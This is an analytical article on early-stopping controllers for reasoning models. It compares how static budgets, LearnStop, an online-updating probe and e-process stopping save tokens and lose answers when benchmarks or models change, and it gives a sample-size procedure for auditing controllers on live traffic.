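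Over the 44 pairs, the unchanged static budget saved 31.1% of the tokens and lost 8.6% of the questions. After recalibration, it saved 20.7% and lost 2.6%. An operator who tracked only the savings would have preferred the unchanged budget, even though it was failing. When the new benchmark had shorter traces, the unchanged budget saved only 6.7% of the tokens, while one calibrated on that benchmark would have saved 24.3%.

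Recalibrating, by repeating the certification on half of the new benchmark's questions, brought the average risk below 5% in every pair, for both policies. Each average is over 50 random splits, so a single recalibration could still have exceeded the target.

LearnStop also has a classifier, which can be kept or retrained. In the 32 pairs with a Qwen3 model, LearnStop saved 23.1% with the old classifier and a new threshold, and 28.2% after retraining, both more than the static budget's 21.1%. In the 12 pairs with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it saved 8.2% with the old classifier and 14.3% after retraining, both less than the static budget's 19.4%.

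New labels are therefore more urgent for the threshold than for the classifier. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues trained the classifier only on other benchmarks and calibrated the threshold on the benchmark in use. In seven of 15 combinations, the saving stayed within three points of the saving from a classifier trained on the benchmark in use. In the other eight, some savings were larger and others smaller. For Qwen3-32B, the saving rose from 19.2% to 28.3% on MMLU-Pro but fell from 19.2% to 4.6% on GPQA Diamond.

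### A probe that keeps learning during the trace

Fresh labels can be slow or expensive to get, so some researchers have tried to build controllers that adapt without them. In Online Reasoning Calibration, Zhou and colleagues use a probe that changes its own weights as it reads each trace. Like other linear probes, it scores the hidden state h at every reasoning step:

s = σ(W · h + b)

If s reaches the threshold, the reasoning ends. If not, the probe updates its weights as if the correct score had been 0, by taking a small step that reduces s²:

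W ← W − 2η · s² · (1 − s) · h

η sets the size of the step, and b changes in the same way. The update lowers the scores of later hidden states that resemble this one. For example, if the score is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the hidden state's squared length is 100, the update lowers W · h by 0.25, so the same state would now score about 0.44. The score of a state pointing in an unrelated direction would barely change. Repeated updates therefore lower the probe's scores for the way the model writes before it has an answer, while the probe should still respond to a new kind of hidden state. The weights return to their starting values for the next question.

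Training runs the updates over whole labeled traces, then adjusts those starting weights so that the scores are low before the first correct answer and high afterwards. Training and setting the threshold still require labels, but the controller doesn't need them while in use.

Zhou and colleagues trained the probe on 3,000 mathematics problems, calibrated it on 1,000 more at a 10% risk target, and applied it unchanged to five other benchmarks. The table compares this probe with an ordinary one whose weights stay fixed. "Errors" is the share of questions on which the controller stopped before the first correct answer, excluding questions the model never solved.

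| Test questions | Steps saved, fixed | Errors, fixed | Steps saved, updating | Errors, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 38.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 2.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3% | 27.0% | 71.5% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9% | 0% | 26.5% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 5.0% |

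On MATH-500, the fixed probe was far too cautious. The updating probe saved more than twice as much, and its error rate stayed well below the target. On GPQA Diamond, however, both had error rates nearly three times the target. The lowest error rate for any updating version was 21.0%, from one with extra learned layers. The AIME error rates are based on very few problems, and the 15% is probably three out of 20.

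Zhou and colleagues say their method gives valid confidence estimates under distribution shift, but their proof assumes that calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. Adapting to each trace therefore doesn't restore the error bound when the questions change. The error count is also lenient, because it treats every stop after the model first reaches the correct answer as correct, even if the model has since changed its answer.

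The updates' contribution is also unclear. Changing η by a factor of 100 altered the savings by less than half a percentage point. The paper presents this as robustness, but it could also mean that the updates do little once the probe is well trained. They do help an untrained probe, raising savings from 17.3% to 25.4% when the starting weights were random. The paper does not report how much the trained probe saves with updates switched off.

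The experiments don't show what happens when the controlled model changes. DeepSeek-R1 generated all the traces, and the three other models in the study only processed them to supply hidden states. Each had its own probe, trained from scratch.

### Betting on the signal

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid calibration altogether. Their controller collects evidence within each trace and stops when there is enough of it. An e-process is a way of measuring evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at every chunk of text that a signal will move in a certain direction. After t chunks the wealth is

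E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λ_tφ_t)

The increment φ, between −1 and 1, records how the signal moved, and λ is the stake, between 0 and 0.5. The gambler has to set each stake before seeing the next increment.

If the increments average zero or less given everything that came before, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and large winnings are unlikely. Ville's inequality makes this exact:

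Pr( E_t ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds over the whole run, so the controller can check the wealth at every chunk without correcting for repeated looks. With a constant increment of 0.4 and a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per chunk. It is 18.5 after 16 chunks and 22.2 after 17, so the controller stops at the 17th.

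The signal that worked best in most tests is stability. At each paragraph break, the software requests a provisional answer and counts how many times in a row it has appeared, up to eight. It divides the count by eight and smooths the result. Two gamblers then bet on this signal:

- The commit stream uses the signal minus its own slow moving average. Its wealth grows while the signal is above its recent trend, and when it reaches the limit, the controller returns the current answer.
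- The abstain stream uses +1 when the signal falls, −1 when it rises and 0 when it stays the same. When its wealth reaches the limit, the controller gives up and hands the question to a fallback.

Both streams adjust their stakes to their earlier increments. A rising signal helps the first stream and hurts the second, so they rarely fire together.

The 5% bound limits how often the commit stream fires when the signal has no tendency to rise above its trend, which would be a false alarm. It does not limit how often the returned answer is wrong. For example, if a model gives the same answer at every chunk and the moving average starts at the signal's first value, the formulas make the commit stream fire at chunk 18, whether the answer is right or wrong. This doesn't count as a false alarm because the signal did rise.

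The abstain stream has a similar gap. If the answer changes at every chunk, the count is always one, so the signal stays at 1/8 and every increment is zero. The controller then never abstains, even though the model is clearly not settling on an answer.

Lee and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of error and measured the second on three open-weight models and four sets of mathematics problems. They counted the questions on which the controller committed to a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected. With α = 10%, this happened on 25.6% of all questions on average. With α = 1%, the average was 13.5%, with a range of 6.8% to 25.0% across the 12 combinations of model and problem set. The static budgets that Dong and colleagues moved without recalibration lost 8.6% on average. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that a rule without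 calibration can do worse than one with the wrong calibration.

The paper's claim that α can stay the same across models and datasets is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The operator can keep the setting, but the share of lost answers varies almost fourfold. A looser version of the bound, which allows for a signal that tends to rise, multiplies α by a constant measured on the traces. For the commit stream this constant was between 158 and 1,118, so at α = 1% the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

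With half the tokens of full reasoning, the method reached 57.4% accuracy, while the best version of Conformal Thinking reached 44.1%. When neither method could abstain, the gap shrank to about two points (56.7% against 54.5%). Conformal Thinking was also at a disadvantage because it had only 50 calibration questions.

Full reasoning scored 72.6%, so these savings come with a large drop in score. The stability version scored 67.7% even when it used 80% of the tokens. Part of the problem is that requesting an answer at every paragraph adds 45–85% to the tokens of a trace that runs to the end.

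Lee and colleagues also applied Conformal Thinking's thresholds, set using Qwen3-8B on AIME, to other models and datasets. With so few labels, they often could not certify strict targets, and at looser targets the thresholds were too conservative and wasted tokens. The conservative thresholds fit the pattern in the benchmark transfers, since AIME problems are hard and produce long traces.

### Auditing a controller in use

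No method here removes the need to measure lost answers on current traffic. An operator can do this with a regular audit:

1. Draw a random sample of recent questions and let the model reason to the end on each.
2. Apply the controller to the same traces and record the answers it would have returned.
3. Grade the questions on which the two answers differ. If they agree, nothing was lost, so those questions need no label.
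4. Divide the number of lost questions by the size of the whole sample and compare the result with the target.
5. If the loss is too high, switch to full reasoning, recalibrate on new questions, and only then turn the controller back on.

Before a planned change of model, prompt or workload, the operator should go straight to the last step. Controllers that save computation can safely default to full reasoning, but a controller that refuses harmful requests has no safe default, because switching it off removes the protection.

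The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real problem from bad luck. The table is for a 5% target, with the alarm set so that a controller losing exactly 5% triggers it less than 5% of the time.

| Questions audited | Losses that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true loss is 10% | If the true loss is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 38% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 55% | over 99% |
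| 169 | 14 | 80% | over 99% |

Fifty questions are enough to notice a failure like the one in the move from GSM8K to MATH-500. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the loss from 5% to 10% requires about 169 questions. At 4,300 tokens per trace, the average for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, that is about 730,000 tokens, a trivial amount of computation for a busy service.

An operator who repeats the audit every week will eventually get a false alarm. An e-process solves this problem, and it works better here than inside a trace because the operator can bet directly on lost answers. The wealth starts at 1, doubles for every lost question, and is multiplied by 0.947 for every other one. If the true loss is 5% or less, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true loss is 10%, it reaches 20 after roughly 160 questions on average. A long good period drives the wealth so low that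 a later failure would take a very long time to show, so the operator should restart the process regularly and accept a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

Some warning signs need no labels. When Dong and colleagues ran their policies in a live serving engine, the share of questions stopped early was within five percentage points of the prediction from recorded traces. A larger change in that share, or in the length of completed traces, is a good reason to bring the next audit forward, though Dong and colleagues did not test any method for detecting a shift. Auditing a fixed set of questions alongside the live sample helps identify the cause. If results on the fixed set change, the model or its settings have probably changed, whereas a change in the live results alone is probably due to different questions.

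Recalibration at a 5% target again needs at least 59 questions, or 72 for a choice between a static budget and LearnStop. The table shows how the savings grow with more, averaged over the 37 benchmark pairs with enough questions to compare:

| New calibration questions | Tokens saved, static budget | Tokens saved, LearnStop with its old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 14.5% |
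| 200 | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Half of the benchmark | 23.8% | 21.3% |

An operator can therefore restart with about 100 labelled questions, recover more than half of the possible saving, and add labels later.

### Code, agents and frontier models

The evidence on how controllers perform when the questions or the model change comes almost entirely from open-weight models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues include one test on code, CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts what a short Python function returns. With two 8-billion-parameter models and 40% of the usual tokens, their method scored 44.7%, against 36.8% for simply cutting the trace. At 80% of the tokens, the two were almost equal (49.2% and 48.6%). The answers are short values such as a number or a list, so the test provides little evidence about writing programs.

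These three groups did not test agents, which act through tools over many steps, or closed frontier models, and their bounds do not cover agents. Audits would be harder in both cases. After stopping its reasoning early, an agent can change files or send messages, so the operator would need a separate copy of the environment to find out what the agent would have done with full reasoning. With a closed model, the provider may hide the reasoning trace or update the model without notice. The operator could still compare final answers at different effort settings on a fixed set of questions, but that would test the setting, not a controller inside the trace.
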